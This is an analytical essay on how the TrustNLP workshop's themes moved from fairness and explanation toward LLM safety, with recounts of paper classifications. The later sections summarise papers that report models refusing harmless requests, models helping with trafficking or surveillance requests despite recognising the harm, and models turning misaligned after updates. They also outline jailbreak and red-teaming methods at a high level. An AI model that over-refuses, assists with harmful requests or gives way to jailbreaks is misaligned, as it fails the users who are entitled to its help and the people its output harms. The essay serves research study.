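# How the TrustNLP workshop moved from fairness and explanation to the safety of large language models, 2021 to 2026

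## The workshop and its calls for papers, 2021 to 2026

Natural language processing (NLP) is the study and building of computer systems that handle human language, such as translation tools and chatbots. Its main professional body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), holds a yearly conference of the same name. Sister conferences include NAACL for North America, EACL for Europe, and EMNLP, which concentrates on empirical methods. Each conference hosts workshops, which are short meetings on narrower subjects with their own organizers, reviewers and papers. TrustNLP, the Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing, has met every year since 2021, four times at NAACL and twice (2023 and 2026) at ACL. It covers what people need from a language system, beyond accuracy, before they rely on it: fair treatment of different groups, protection of private data, understandable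 reasons for outputs, resistance to attack, and avoidance of harm.

The workshop's six editions cover the years in which large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and can generate text and follow instructions, came to dominate the field. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) classified all 144 papers in the workshop's proceedings and found a move from explaining the decisions of finished models towards controlling systems that generate text. Twelve of the study's thirteen authors have served as organizers of the workshop, so they know the material well but are describing their own work. The documents the organizers issued at the time are a useful check on the study, especially the calls for papers, which publicly invited submissions and listed topics of interest.

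### How the workshop runs

ACL and its sister conferences choose their workshops together. Under ACL's *Joint Call for Workshop Proposals* for 2023, the co-chairs assigned each workshop to EACL, ACL or EMNLP, based partly on the proposers' location preferences and technical needs. NAACL described the same arrangement for 2022. The workshop's move to ACL in 2023 is therefore probably weak evidence about its agenda, since NAACL was not among that year's options. Proposals for 2023 had to be ready to go out as a call within a week of the decision in mid-December. They were due on 15 November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the organizers wrote their first plan for 2023 before that release.

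The organizing group has changed slowly. TrustNLP's *First Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists seven organizers, four of whom worked at Alexa AI, the research group behind Amazon's voice assistant. A fifth, Kai-Wei Chang of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was also a visiting academic at Amazon. Chang and Amazon's Jwala Dhamala have helped to organize all six editions, and Aram Galstyan of the University of Southern California joined them in 2022. TrustNLP's latest call, *The 6th Trustworthy NLP Workshop at ACL 2026*, lists thirteen organizers. Seven have an Amazon affiliation, two work at Meta and one works at the bank Capital One. The other three are at UCLA, the University of Texas at Austin and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator.

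Amazon sponsored the workshop in 2023 and 2024, Capital One joined as a sponsor in 2025, and Meta joined in 2026. All three companies employed at least one organizer. In the 2026 call, the organizers promised to spend the money on diversity, participation and mentoring. The documents don't link any sponsor to a topic, but many of the people who wrote the topic lists worked at companies that build language products. "Industry applications of Trustworthy NLP" is the only topic that appears word for word in the 2021, 2025 and 2026 lists.

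An accepted paper can follow one of two tracks. An archival paper goes into the proceedings, the permanent published record, which ACL keeps in its online library, the ACL Anthology. A non-archival paper is presented at the workshop and may be linked from the workshop's website, but it does not go into the proceedings. Dhamala (2021) explained in *CFP*, the call sent to several mailing lists that March, that the non-archival track lets authors bring work they have also submitted elsewhere.

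This distinction affects any count of the workshop's topics, because Gupta and colleagues classified only archival papers. ACL's 2023 conference page for the workshop, *TrustNLP*, includes two papers on private data in LLM prompts. One describes an attack that reveals whether particular data were in the prompt, and the other describes a method for limiting such leaks. Neither is in the proceedings, so a count of the proceedings understates how much participants heard about privacy that year.

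Reviewing is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. The only criterion stated in the calls of 2021, 2025 and 2026 is relevance to the workshop's themes, which gives the topic list some formal weight. TrustNLP's 2025 call, *Fifth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing*, also offered a fast track for papers that reviewers for ACL, EMNLP, EACL or their shared reviewing system had already rated above 2.5 on average for soundness or excitement. Authors attached the old reviews and a note on what they had revised. The organizers raised the threshold to 2.75 in 2026. Some of the workshop's papers thus come from the same pool of manuscripts as those of the main conferences.

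### From eight topics to thirteen

In the first call, the organizers asked for work on models that are "explainable, fair, privacy-preserving, causal, and robust", a phrase they credited to the Trustworthy ML Initiative. Dhamala's posting lists eight topics. The first is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any result. The others are fairness and bias, explainability and interpretability, accountability, ethics, industry applications, causal inference (working out what effects a change would have, rather than which things merely occur together), and "secure and trustworthy data generation". The word "robust" appears in the opening sentence but not in the list. No topic mentions attacks, and the call does not mention chatbots or language models as a class.

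The introduction to TrustNLP's 2021 proceedings fits that list. The organizers wrote about virtual assistants, recommendation systems and personal healthcare management, and about a research community that had long pursued accuracy and was now adding two constraints, fairness and privacy. They complained that researchers rarely considered the two together. To check whether a system treats groups fairly, a developer needs to know which group each user belongs to, which is the kind of information a privacy rule would withhold.

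The introductions of 2023 and 2024 repeat the same example, lightly reworded. In the organizers' own study, Gupta and colleagues say the defining contribution of the 2024 edition was recognizing that different aspects of trust conflict. That may be true of the accepted papers, but the organizers had already raised this concern on the first page of the first proceedings.

The evidence for 2022 is thin and indirect, and none of it points to attacks or safety. TrustNLP's *The 2nd Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2022) has no introduction or list of topics, and searches have not turned up that year's call for papers. Amazon Science's *Workshops on trustworthy NLP help build community* presents the 2022 workshop as part of a trend towards research on fairness and privacy. One invited speaker, Fei Wang of Cornell, warned about medical datasets that people assemble from other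 datasets and pass on under new names. Another, Diyi Yang of Georgia Tech, spoke about how far users trust messages that AI has helped to write.

The timetable may have played a part. NAACL's *Workshops* also lists, for the same day, a workshop on online abuse and one on adversarial data collection, in which people write examples meant to fool a model. Authors with papers on those subjects could send them to these more specialized workshops.

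By July 2023, the organizers had added "safe" to their 2021 list of the field's aims, which was otherwise unchanged. In TrustNLP's *The Third Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2023), they named ChatGPT and the image generator Dall-E, wrote of challenges to "their safe and ethical use", and listed the aims as models that are "more fair, safe, and privacy-preserving". In TrustNLP's *The Fourth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2024), they described the newest products, from Anthropic's Claude 2.0 to OpenAI's video generator Sora, and then listed the aims as fairness, safety, privacy and transparency.

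These introductions are better evidence of what the organizers had in mind than of what they accepted. In both 2023 and 2024, the organizers described the papers in the same words, as work on "fairness, robustness, factuality, privacy, explainability, and model analysis". Yet Gupta and colleagues found no privacy paper in the 2024 proceedings. The organizers may have been counting non-archival papers too, but it looks more likely that somebody reused the 2023 sentence.

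Neither of those volumes prints a list of topics, and the calls for 2023 and 2024 are missing, like the one for 2022. The next available list after 2021 is therefore the 2025 one, which TrustNLP's *The 5th Workshop on Trustworthy NLP* (2025) reprints. It differs greatly from the 2021 list. Eight of its eleven topics mention LLMs by name. One covers red-teaming (deliberately searching for inputs that make a model fail or cause harm), backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model), and other attacks and defences "for LLM safety". Another covers misinformation and hallucination (false or unsupported output). Robustness has its own topic. The list no longer includes differential privacy, causal inference, accountability or ethics. The organizers also wrote a new summary of the accepted papers that year, which added jailbreaking (getting a model to produce content it was trained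 to refuse) and uncertainty estimation, and left out explainability.

The 2025 list also includes alignment, which means making a model act in accordance with human values or its developers' intentions. The organizers listed it separately from the attacks, alongside fairness, methods for finding out what people prefer, and "participatory NLP", in which the people a system affects help to shape it. Grouped this way, alignment reads more as a question about whose values a model should follow than as one about keeping a dangerous system under control.

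Then in 2026 much of the old list came back. The three surviving lists compare as follows, with the organizers' wording shortened.

| Subject | 2021 (8 topics) | 2025 (11 topics) | 2026 (13 topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Differential privacy | Data privacy and leakage in LLMs | Privacy-preserving training; unlearning and model editing |
| Fairness | Fairness and bias | Bias in multimodal models; fairness with alignment | Fairness and bias, as in 2021; causal inference and fair ML |
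| Explanation | Explainability and interpretability | The same, for LLM generation | As in 2021 |
| Ethics and accountability | One topic each | None | Ethics with dual use; accountability with safety and robustness |
| Robustness | Opening sentence only | Robustness of LLMs | Opening sentence; also with accountability and safety |
| Attacks | None | Red-teaming, backdoors, attacks and defences | As in 2025 |
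| False output | None | Hallucination and misinformation | Hallucination and "unqualified suggestion" |
| Alignment | None | With fairness and human preferences | None |

TrustNLP's 2026 call also reuses the five adjectives from 2021, but no longer credits their source. Its additions include unlearning, which means removing particular information from a trained model, and dual use, the problem that a helpful capability can also be used for harm. The preamble discusses agents at length, meaning models that carry out tasks such as coding or browsing the web for a user, but none of the thirteen topics mentions them, and only two mention LLMs. No topic mentions alignment, although Gupta and colleagues counted more papers on ethics and safety that year than ever before.

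"Safe" or "safety" appears in none of the 2021 topics, one of the 2025 topics and three of the 2026 topics, so the 2026 changes were not a retreat from safety. The red-teaming entry stayed the same, while the entry on preferences and participation was dropped. The organizers may not have restored the older wording deliberately. The 2026 call still gives 2025 dates for several deadlines and for the workshop itself, so they were clearly editing an earlier text. Phrases that look new or revived in 2026 may have appeared in the calls of 2022, 2023 or 2024, in which case the 2025 list would be the exception. Because those three calls are missing, the changes can be dated only roughly. Safety entered the organizers' introductions by mid-2023, and attacks, hallucination and alignment entered the topic list after the spring of 2021 and no later than the 2025 call.

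Gupta and colleagues treat the workshop as a sensitive gauge of the field, partly because they see its scope as deliberately narrow, centred on generative and interactive systems and distinct from AI ethics in general. That description fits the 2025 call well but not the 2021 call, which listed ethics and accountability as topics in their own right and did not mention language generation. Part of any change in the papers may therefore come from a change in what the organizers asked for.

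### How much the organizers selected

The calls influence which papers are submitted, and reviewers then choose among them. For three of the years, the introductions give enough figures to show how much reviewing mattered.

| Edition | Submitted | Accepted | In the proceedings | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | not given | 11 | 8 | unknown |
| 2022 | not given | not given | 8 | unknown |
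| 2023 | 57 | 41 | 28 | 72% |
| 2024 | 44 | 40 | 21 | 91% |
| 2025 | 66 | 45 | 38 | 68% |
| 2026 | not found | not found | 41 | unknown |

A few of these counts differ by one between sources. In 2021 the organizers reported eleven acceptances, two of them non-archival, which should leave nine papers, but the contents page lists eight. The 2022 contents page lists nine papers, while the Anthology's page, *Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing (TrustNLP)*, lists eight plus the front matter. For 2025 the introduction gives 37 and the contents page 38. Gupta and colleagues' total of 144 matches the Anthology.

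The counts in the proceedings column also rise and fall more than the number of accepted papers. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of printed papers fell by a quarter, from 28 to 21, although the number accepted barely changed, from 41 to 40. More authors kept their work out of the proceedings in 2024, when 19 accepted papers were non-archival, up from 13 in 2023. A classification of the 2024 proceedings therefore covers only slightly more than half of the accepted papers.

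These acceptance rates are very high for a scientific conference. They combine the two tracks, though, and the rate for archival papers alone could be lower, because a non-archival paper that has already passed review elsewhere is easy to accept. The archival rate would be lowest if every rejected paper had been meant for the proceedings. It would then be 64% in 2023 (28 out of 44), 84% in 2024 and about 64% in 2025.

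The mix of subjects in the proceedings therefore largely reflects what authors chose to submit. This inference is strongest for 2024, when the organizers rejected only four papers, too few to have changed the mix much. In 2025 they rejected 21 of 66, and if those were concentrated in one subject, the proceedings would underrepresent it. The organizers have not published the subjects of rejected papers, so outsiders cannot check. Authors read the call before deciding where to send a paper, so the topics it lists may also influence what they submit, though every surviving list includes a note that topics are not limited to those named.

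## What the accepted papers were about

The organizers rejected few papers, so the proceedings largely reflect what authors chose to write about. Gupta and colleagues produced the only count that covers all six volumes, sorting the 144 archival papers into six overlapping classes. They also published each paper's label, so the count can be checked, and most of the trends they describe hold up. The main exception is the trend in safety work, which depends on how jailbreak papers are classified.

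### How the study sorted the papers

The classes come mainly from two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing models. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives: toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, machine ethics, fairness and three aspects of robustness. *TrustLLM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposed eight principles for trustworthy LLMs and included tests for six of them: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Kai-Wei Chang, one of the workshop's organizers, is a co-author of both *TrustLLM* and the organizers' study.

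Gupta and colleagues started from the six *TrustLLM* classes and changed them in three ways. They put toxicity under fairness, since toxic text may target marginalized groups. They merged safety with machine ethics, calling the two "methodologically intertwined". And they added explainability, which neither benchmark tests, because it dominated the workshop's first two years. The merger is a matter of choice: *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) still treats safety and machine ethics as separate classes. The instructions to annotators define the final six roughly as follows:

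- Fairness and bias: social bias and toxicity, in a model's outputs or its internal representations.
- Robustness and adversarial work: attacks and defences, backdoors, jailbreaks, red-teaming and resistance to altered inputs.
- Privacy: anonymizing text, protecting personal data, recovering training data from a model, and unlearning.
- Machine ethics and safety: alignment with human values, safety guardrails, harmful content and moral reasoning.
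- Truthfulness: hallucination, factual accuracy, and whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.
- Explainability: methods for explaining a model's outputs or examining its internal workings.

One of the study's authors read the title and abstract of every paper and marked each class that was a primary focus. Two LLMs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0, did the same with the same definitions. All three agreed completely on 87 papers. The author then reviewed the other 57 alongside the models' suggestions and chose the final labels. No second person labelled the papers, so the study has no measure of agreement between human readers.

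For each class, Gupta and colleagues measured the agreement between the human's first labels and each model's labels with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of papers on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree if each assigned the label at random, but as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Privacy scored 0.88 with both models. Machine ethics and safety scored lowest, at 0.53 with Sonnet and 0.51 with Nova.

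The study also reports that the models matched the human on 92.2% and 90.5% of individual decisions. These figures make the agreement look stronger than it is, because most papers don't belong to most classes. An annotator who never assigned any label would have matched the human's final labels on 711 of the 864 decisions, or 82%. For safety alone, that annotator would have matched 86%, with a kappa of 0. Gupta and colleagues describe agreement as above 0.7 for four of the six classes, which is true of Sonnet, but Nova exceeded 0.7 on only three.

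### From counts to shares

The proceedings grew from 8 papers to 41, so a class could gain papers and still make up a smaller share of the total. The study's table gives only counts, so the one below adds each class's share of that year's papers. The shares do not sum to 100% because 20 papers have two labels and 11 have none.

| Class | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
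| Fairness and bias | 2 (25%) | 3 (38%) | 6 (21%) | 6 (29%) | 7 (18%) | 6 (15%) | 30 (21%) |
| Robustness and adversarial | 0 | 0 | 6 (21%) | 5 (24%) | 8 (21%) | 8 (20%) | 27 (19%) |
| Privacy | 1 (13%) | 0 | 6 (21%) | 0 | 1 (3%) | 1 (2%) | 9 (6%) |
| Machine ethics and safety | 0 | 2 (25%) | 3 (11%) | 3 (14%) | 3 (8%) | 9 (22%) | 20 (14%) |
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 (21%) | 5 (24%) | 14 (37%) | 13 (32%) | 38 (26%) |
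| Explainability | 5 (63%) | 4 (50%) | 2 (7%) | 3 (14%) | 2 (5%) | 13 (32%) | 29 (20%) |
| Papers | 8 | 8 | 28 | 21 | 38 | 41 | 144 |

Gupta and colleagues call fairness the most stable class because it appears every year. The number of fairness papers tripled between 2021 and 2026, but their share fell from 25% to 15%. Robustness first appeared in 2023, and its share has been steadier since then, at between 20% and 24%. Explanation was the main subject at the start, accounting for nine of the first sixteen papers, even though the first call for papers mentioned robustness in its opening sentence.

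A single label can noticeably change the early percentages, because each paper in a volume of eight counts for 12.5 points. In 2022, Li, Ma and Lin published an analysis of which parts of a question-answering system account for its accuracy. Both models labelled it as explainability, while the human gave it no label. Yet Gupta and colleagues describe it in their text as a forerunner of later research into models' inner workings. If they had counted it as explainability, that category's share would have been 63% in 2022, the same as in 2021.

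The 25% for safety in 2022 also needs careful reading because it represents two papers. In one, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir examined the moral views of Delphi, a system built to make ethical judgements. The other is *The Cycle of Trust and Responsibility in Outsourced AI*. Both fit the safety class, which includes machine ethics, but neither is about stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous answers, so the 2022 figure is a poor baseline for the later ones.

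Some of the study's own statements do not match its table:

- The abstract puts truthfulness at 37% of papers "by 2025-2026". That is the figure for 2025 alone. The two years together give 27 of 79 papers, or 34%, and the class shrank slightly in 2026.
- The section on the 2026 edition gives 11 explainability papers and 8 safety papers, while the table gives 13 and 9. The individual labels support the table.
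- The same section calls truthfulness the most common class of 2026. In the table it ties with explainability at 13.
- The text describes "steady growth" in safety. The counts are 0, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 9, which is a plateau followed by a jump.
- The text says privacy first emerged in 2023, but the table has a privacy paper in 2021.

These errors are small and don't change the overall pattern, in which truthfulness rose as a topic and explainability fell and then returned. The jump in safety is less certain, for a different reason.

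### Are jailbreak papers safety papers?

*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, by Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, appeared in the *Proceedings of the 5th Workshop on Trustworthy NLP* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025). It presents a method that automates conversations in several languages to find prompts that lead a model to give unsafe responses. The abstract describes alignment as the effort to prevent such responses, and red-teaming as a popular way to evaluate safety risks.

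An annotator following the instructions could reasonably mark the paper as both robustness, whose definition includes red-teaming, and safety, whose definition includes guardrails and harmful content. Both models marked both classes. Because the annotators disagreed, the paper went back to the human, who chose robustness alone.

That decision is defensible under the instructions, but the instructions differ from both benchmarks they are based on. Huang and colleagues test jailbreaks under safety, together with toxicity and misuse. Wang and colleagues use jailbreaking prompts in their tests of toxicity and machine ethics, while their three robustness tests cover deliberately altered text, unfamiliar styles or subjects, and misleading examples placed in the prompt. Under either scheme, a paper about getting a model to produce harmful text would not normally count as robustness alone.

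The human treated all six of the 2025 papers on jailbreaks and red-teaming in this way. Besides the one by Singhania and colleagues, they are:

- a Polish red-teaming dataset by Krasnodębska and colleagues;
- an overview of red-teaming by Purpura and colleagues;
- a jailbreak that combines images with text, by Cheng and colleagues;
- a defence by Kim and Cho in which the model revises its own answers;
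- a defence by Rahman and Harris that summarizes prompts to expose harmful requests.

Sonnet added a safety label to five of the six papers and Nova to four. Each paper got the label from at least one model.

The three 2025 papers that the human did label as safety are an odd group. The one by Liu and colleagues, who asked whether small models can correct their own unethical outputs, clearly belongs. Zhang and colleagues worked on controlling several features of generated text at once, including toxicity. Pavlich and colleagues built a dataset for querying a smart building's records and spotting malicious network traffic, and neither model gave that paper any label. A search for 2025 safety research using the study's labels would find the network-traffic paper and miss all the jailbreak papers.

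The human also did not apply the narrow reading every year. Fu and colleagues' 2024 paper on training LLMs to handle malicious documents safely received both labels, as did a 2026 paper on how models' safety degrades under repeated attacks.

### A recount

The recount below includes every paper that the human labelled as safety. It also includes any paper that the human labelled as robustness but not safety, if at least one of the two models labelled it as safety. Anyone with the published labels can repeat the recount. The last column uses a stricter rule and counts a paper only if at least two of the three annotators labelled it as safety.

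| Edition | Study's count | Papers added | Recount | Two of three annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 | 2 (25%) | 2 (25%) |
| 2023 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 0 | 3 (11%) | 3 (11%) |
| 2024 | 3 of 21 (14%) | 2 | 5 (24%) | 4 (19%) |
| 2025 | 3 of 38 (8%) | 6 | 9 (24%) | 5 (13%) |
| 2026 | 9 of 41 (22%) | 3 | 12 (29%) | about 10 (24%) |

The abstracts suggest that the rule picks out the right papers for 2024 and 2025. The two additions in 2024 are a jailbreak by Upadhayay and Behzadan that mixes languages within a prompt, and a paper by Lal and colleagues on finding new attacks against classifiers that screen for harmful text. The rule leaves out robustness papers with no such connection, such as an attack on the older language model BERT and a test of whether small changes in a request disrupt a model's use of software tools.

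The 2026 additions are more mixed. Bakman and colleagues studied models that pass safety tests and then become misaligned after a harmless update, and Xue and colleagues studied models that refuse harmless requests. The third is *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese*. The rule misses a paper on jailbreaking models into revealing personal information, which all three annotators labelled as robustness and privacy. Including it would raise the 2026 figure to 13 papers, or 32%.

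Under the study's labels, safety papers made up a small share of the total through 2025, and that share nearly tripled in 2026. In the recount, the share more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, stayed level in 2025, and rose modestly in 2026. The recount raises the six-year total from 20 safety papers to 31, which moves safety from fifth place to second, behind truthfulness.

The stricter count falls between the study's figure and the recount, with a shallower dip in 2025 than the study's. But its annotators all worked from instructions that list jailbreaks under robustness, so it probably understates the safety work. The recount seems the better measure of how much research dealt with harmful behaviour by LLMs. The study's figure is closer to a count of papers on ethics and alignment, and leaves out most of the research on attacks.

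The size of the 2026 jump may also be overstated. The human gave two labels to just one paper in 2025 but to eleven in 2026, while Sonnet gave more than one label to nine papers in 2025 and to about a dozen in 2026. The papers may have become somewhat broader, but most of the increase in the human's two-label papers seems to come from a change in how the human labelled them.

Differences in labelling also affect explainability's share. Yang and colleagues (2025) searched for the components inside language models that contribute to stereotypes, and Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) studied how models represent gender internally. The human labelled both papers as fairness only, while Sonnet added explainability. With these two included, explainability would have had four papers in 2025, or 11%, instead of 5%. Its share still roughly triples in 2026, so its return depends less on the labelling than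 the jump in safety does.

### Who counted, and what they left out

Some of the organizers who conducted the study also wrote papers it classifies. For example, four of them co-wrote a 2024 paper on reducing bias through added instructions. All three annotators labelled that paper as fairness, and nothing in the labels suggests that the organizers favoured their own work. The greater weakness is that one person settled every disputed case, in a class where the annotators often disagreed.

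The restriction to archival papers matters most for 2024, when 19 of the 40 papers that TrustNLP accepted were left out of the proceedings. In the recount, five of the 21 printed papers, or 24%, were about safety. Safety's share of all 40 accepted papers could be anywhere from 13%, if none of the other 19 dealt with it, to 60%, if all of them did, though neither extreme is likely. The recount shows safety's share more than doubling in 2024, but the omission of those 19 papers makes the timing of that rise less certain.

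## What the papers tested and found

Papers in the same class can differ greatly. The explainability class, for example, includes a 2021 paper on film reviews and a 2026 paper on the internal activity of a language model. Comparing earlier and later papers on similar questions shows changes that don't appear in the counts.

### Explaining a decision and examining a model

In the workshop's first years, explaining a model usually meant explaining one decision at a time. A post-hoc explanation method estimates how much each word of the input contributed to one of a trained model's outputs. If the model classified a review as positive, the method might highlight the words that most influenced that decision.

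Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, wanted to know whether such highlights help developers find faults. They were interested in models that are right for the wrong reasons, because they have learned a coincidence in the training data. Ordinary accuracy tests miss these faults when the test data contain the same coincidence. The proposal was to plant known faults, called decoys, and see whether people could find them. Two quantities describe a decoy:

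- coverage = examples containing the decoy / all examples
- productivity = the largest number of those examples sharing one label / examples containing the decoy

In a small demonstration, Idahl and colleagues removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from a set of film-review sentences. Every remaining sentence with the word was positive, which gave it a productivity of 1. They then trained BERT to classify the sentences, and its accuracy on test sentences containing "movie" fell to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. But fewer than 3.3% of sentences contained the word, so a developer checking explanations at random would rarely see the fault. Earlier evaluations had mostly avoided this difficulty by showing people only the faulty cases. Idahl and colleagues did not test any people, so they left open whether explanations help.

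Mechanistic interpretability, which accounts for much of the return of explanation as a topic in 2026, studies how a model works internally. Each layer of a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict some property of the text from those numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden state and see if the output changes, which is called steering. Unlike a highlighted sentence, which explains one decision, a claim about a model's internals covers many inputs, and an experiment can refute it.

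Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested one such claim, that models represent different kinds of reasoning differently, in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They gave Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba, 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for deduction, one for induction and one for abduction (choosing the best explanation of some facts). A probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but it might only have recognized the benchmark, since each kind came from a different one. Sahoo and colleagues then removed whatever they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

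This drop is weaker evidence than it appears, because the benchmark and the reasoning label match exactly, so removing one removes nearly everything that could distinguish the other. Sahoo and colleagues concede that their control may have removed a genuine signal. Their steering test corrected 40.0% of wrong answers, against 31.7% for random changes, but it used at most 15 questions and could easily have missed a real effect. The model's written reasoning matched the expected kind 42.5% of the time. They treat this as close to chance, but it is about nine points above chance, and over several hundred answers a gap that large is not due to luck.

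The experiment shows that a perfect probe score means little when labels and sources coincide. It does not show that the model reasons the same way throughout, although the paper suggests this. The problem resembles the planted fault of 2021, except that here the researchers' own probe may have used the source as a shortcut.

Other 2026 papers relied more on intervention. Gupta and colleagues report that editing a single layer easily corrupted a model's recall of facts but rarely repaired it. Breaking a behaviour by changing a component therefore doesn't prove that changing the component can also fix it.

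### Bias in a corpus and bias in generated text

In *Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing Across Human Languages* (2021), Matthews and colleagues studied Wikipedia text in nine languages, including Arabic, German, Farsi and Urdu. According to Gupta and colleagues, the study found that gender bias is a problem beyond English and that measures designed for English need careful adaptation for other languages. In the same volume, Azarpanah and Farhadloo showed that the bias found in word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) can vary substantially depending on the statistic used to measure it.

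By 2026, researchers were measuring bias in what models write. Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025) generated 100,800 texts in ten South Asian languages for *Purdah and Patriarchy*, a paper presented at the 2026 workshop. (Purdah refers to practices that restrict women's visibility and social roles.) The prompts asked for stories, to-do lists, and descriptions of hobbies and values. They covered 48 identities, each combining religion, gender, marital status and number of children.

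The researchers translated the texts into English and searched them for 923 terms they had linked to social expectations in the region. A term scored higher the more often it appeared in texts about an identity, and lower if it appeared across many identities and tasks. Texts about women scored higher, most clearly in to-do lists in the Indo-Aryan languages, such as Hindi and Urdu. Women's lists featured words like "chore" and "housewife", while men's had only a weak link to "responsibility". Asking the model to remove the bias barely helped. Detailed instructions reduced scores slightly in the Dravidian languages, such as Tamil, and made no notable difference in the Indo-Aryan ones.

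The score counts words regardless of how a text uses them. The list also includes positive terms, so a high score does not necessarily indicate harm. Because the list is based on research about patriarchy, it may contain more words about women in the first place. All the texts came from mT0-xxl, a 2022 model, so the results are weak evidence about newer chatbots. Designing a measure that works across languages is still difficult, as it was in 2021. But the later study can show a consequence that a corpus study cannot, since a user who asks for a to-do list could receive one of these texts.

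### Moral judgements and harmful requests

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, classified descriptions of actions as good, bad or a matter of discretion. Its developers trained it on 1.7 million human judgements without giving it any general moral principles. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) adapted three psychological questionnaires to find out what principles Delphi had learned.

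Delphi ranked personal autonomy above community and religion, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. It agreed with every statement that all people's welfare counts equally, and with none that justified harming someone for a greater good. These answers resemble the views of young, liberal, educated Westerners, who probably supplied most of the training judgements. The resemblance does not prove that the annotators' views shaped Delphi's answers, though. None of the datasets recorded the annotators' politics, and for some datasets, little is known about the annotators except that they were online crowd workers.

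The results from short stories were less clear. Delphi rated it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, which did not fit the pattern of its questionnaire answers. It also rated 11 of 16 mere breaches of convention as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. Fraser and colleagues acknowledged that Delphi was sensitive to wording and that the questionnaires were designed for people. They also doubted that a model of people's moral opinions would show how a machine ought to act.

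*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026), a version of a paper from the 2026 workshop, measured the gap between models' judgement and their actions. It tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 20 scenarios in each of seven areas of wrongdoing. Each scenario had two prompts, one asking the model to analyse a harm and the other asking for help committing it. Running each prompt three times on each model produced 4,200 responses.

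The models gave substantial help in 14.7% of responses to requests about human trafficking and 85.7% of those about surveillance. Meta's Llama 3.3 never helped with environmental crimes but helped with about half of the surveillance requests. In 79% of pairings of a model with a surveillance scenario, and 4% of those with a trafficking scenario, the model identified the harm when asked for an analysis but still helped when asked to.

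The percentages depend on how Bugaud defined help. Under a stricter definition, the surveillance figure falls to 56.7% and the trafficking figure to 1.7%, but the contrast remains. A language model scored the responses, and a second model agreed closely on a sample of 140, but no person checked the scores. Bugaud also tested five closed models through GitHub Copilot, a coding product with its own safeguards. Their average rates ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1. Science fraud and surveillance again had the highest averages, although the order varied between models.

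Bugaud calls this unevenness unpredictable and points out that models refused more often where specific criminal laws exist. That explanation is tentative because the study covers only seven areas, chosen partly for their legal differences. Some of the variation may also be reasonable, since designing workplace monitoring can be lawful and is usually less serious than trafficking. The results still give good reason to distrust a single safety score, because a model that rarely helps on average may nearly always help in one area.

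### From altered inputs to jailbreaks

The attack papers of 2023 mostly continued an older line of research, in which small changes to a text cause a model to misclassify it. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues on altering syllables in Tibetan script, and by Raina and Gales on how vulnerable individual inputs are to attack. In a typical study of this kind, the researcher knows the correct label and checks whether the altered text changes the model's answer. The harm is an error, such as a filter letting through a message it should have blocked.

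In a jailbreak, by contrast, the model may interpret the request correctly. The self-revision defence in Kim and Cho's *Break the Breakout* (2024, in the 2025 proceedings) uses a particular format and needs no further training. Gupta and colleagues report that it made attacks less successful even on models without safety training. But it may take several rounds, which increases the computation each answer needs, and it does not work for every model.

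Jailbreak results are harder to compare across studies because someone has to judge whether each response is harmful, and there is no single right label. A defence must also leave ordinary answers intact, because a model could block every attack by refusing everything.

### Hallucination

The 2021 and 2022 proceedings had no papers on hallucination or a similar problem. Most papers in those years dealt with systems that choose from fixed answers, which can be wrong but do not make up references or add unsupported claims to a summary. Work on hallucination first appeared in 2023, with papers on factual errors in summaries and on whether a model's answers agree when the prompt changes.

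Shi and colleagues (2025) extended the idea of agreement. Their method generates several candidate answers to a question and measures how much they differ. Wide disagreement suggests that the question is ambiguous, so the system can detect ambiguity before it answers. According to Gupta and colleagues, the method also brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy on answerable questions. But a model can give the same false answer every time, so agreement doesn't show that an answer is correct.

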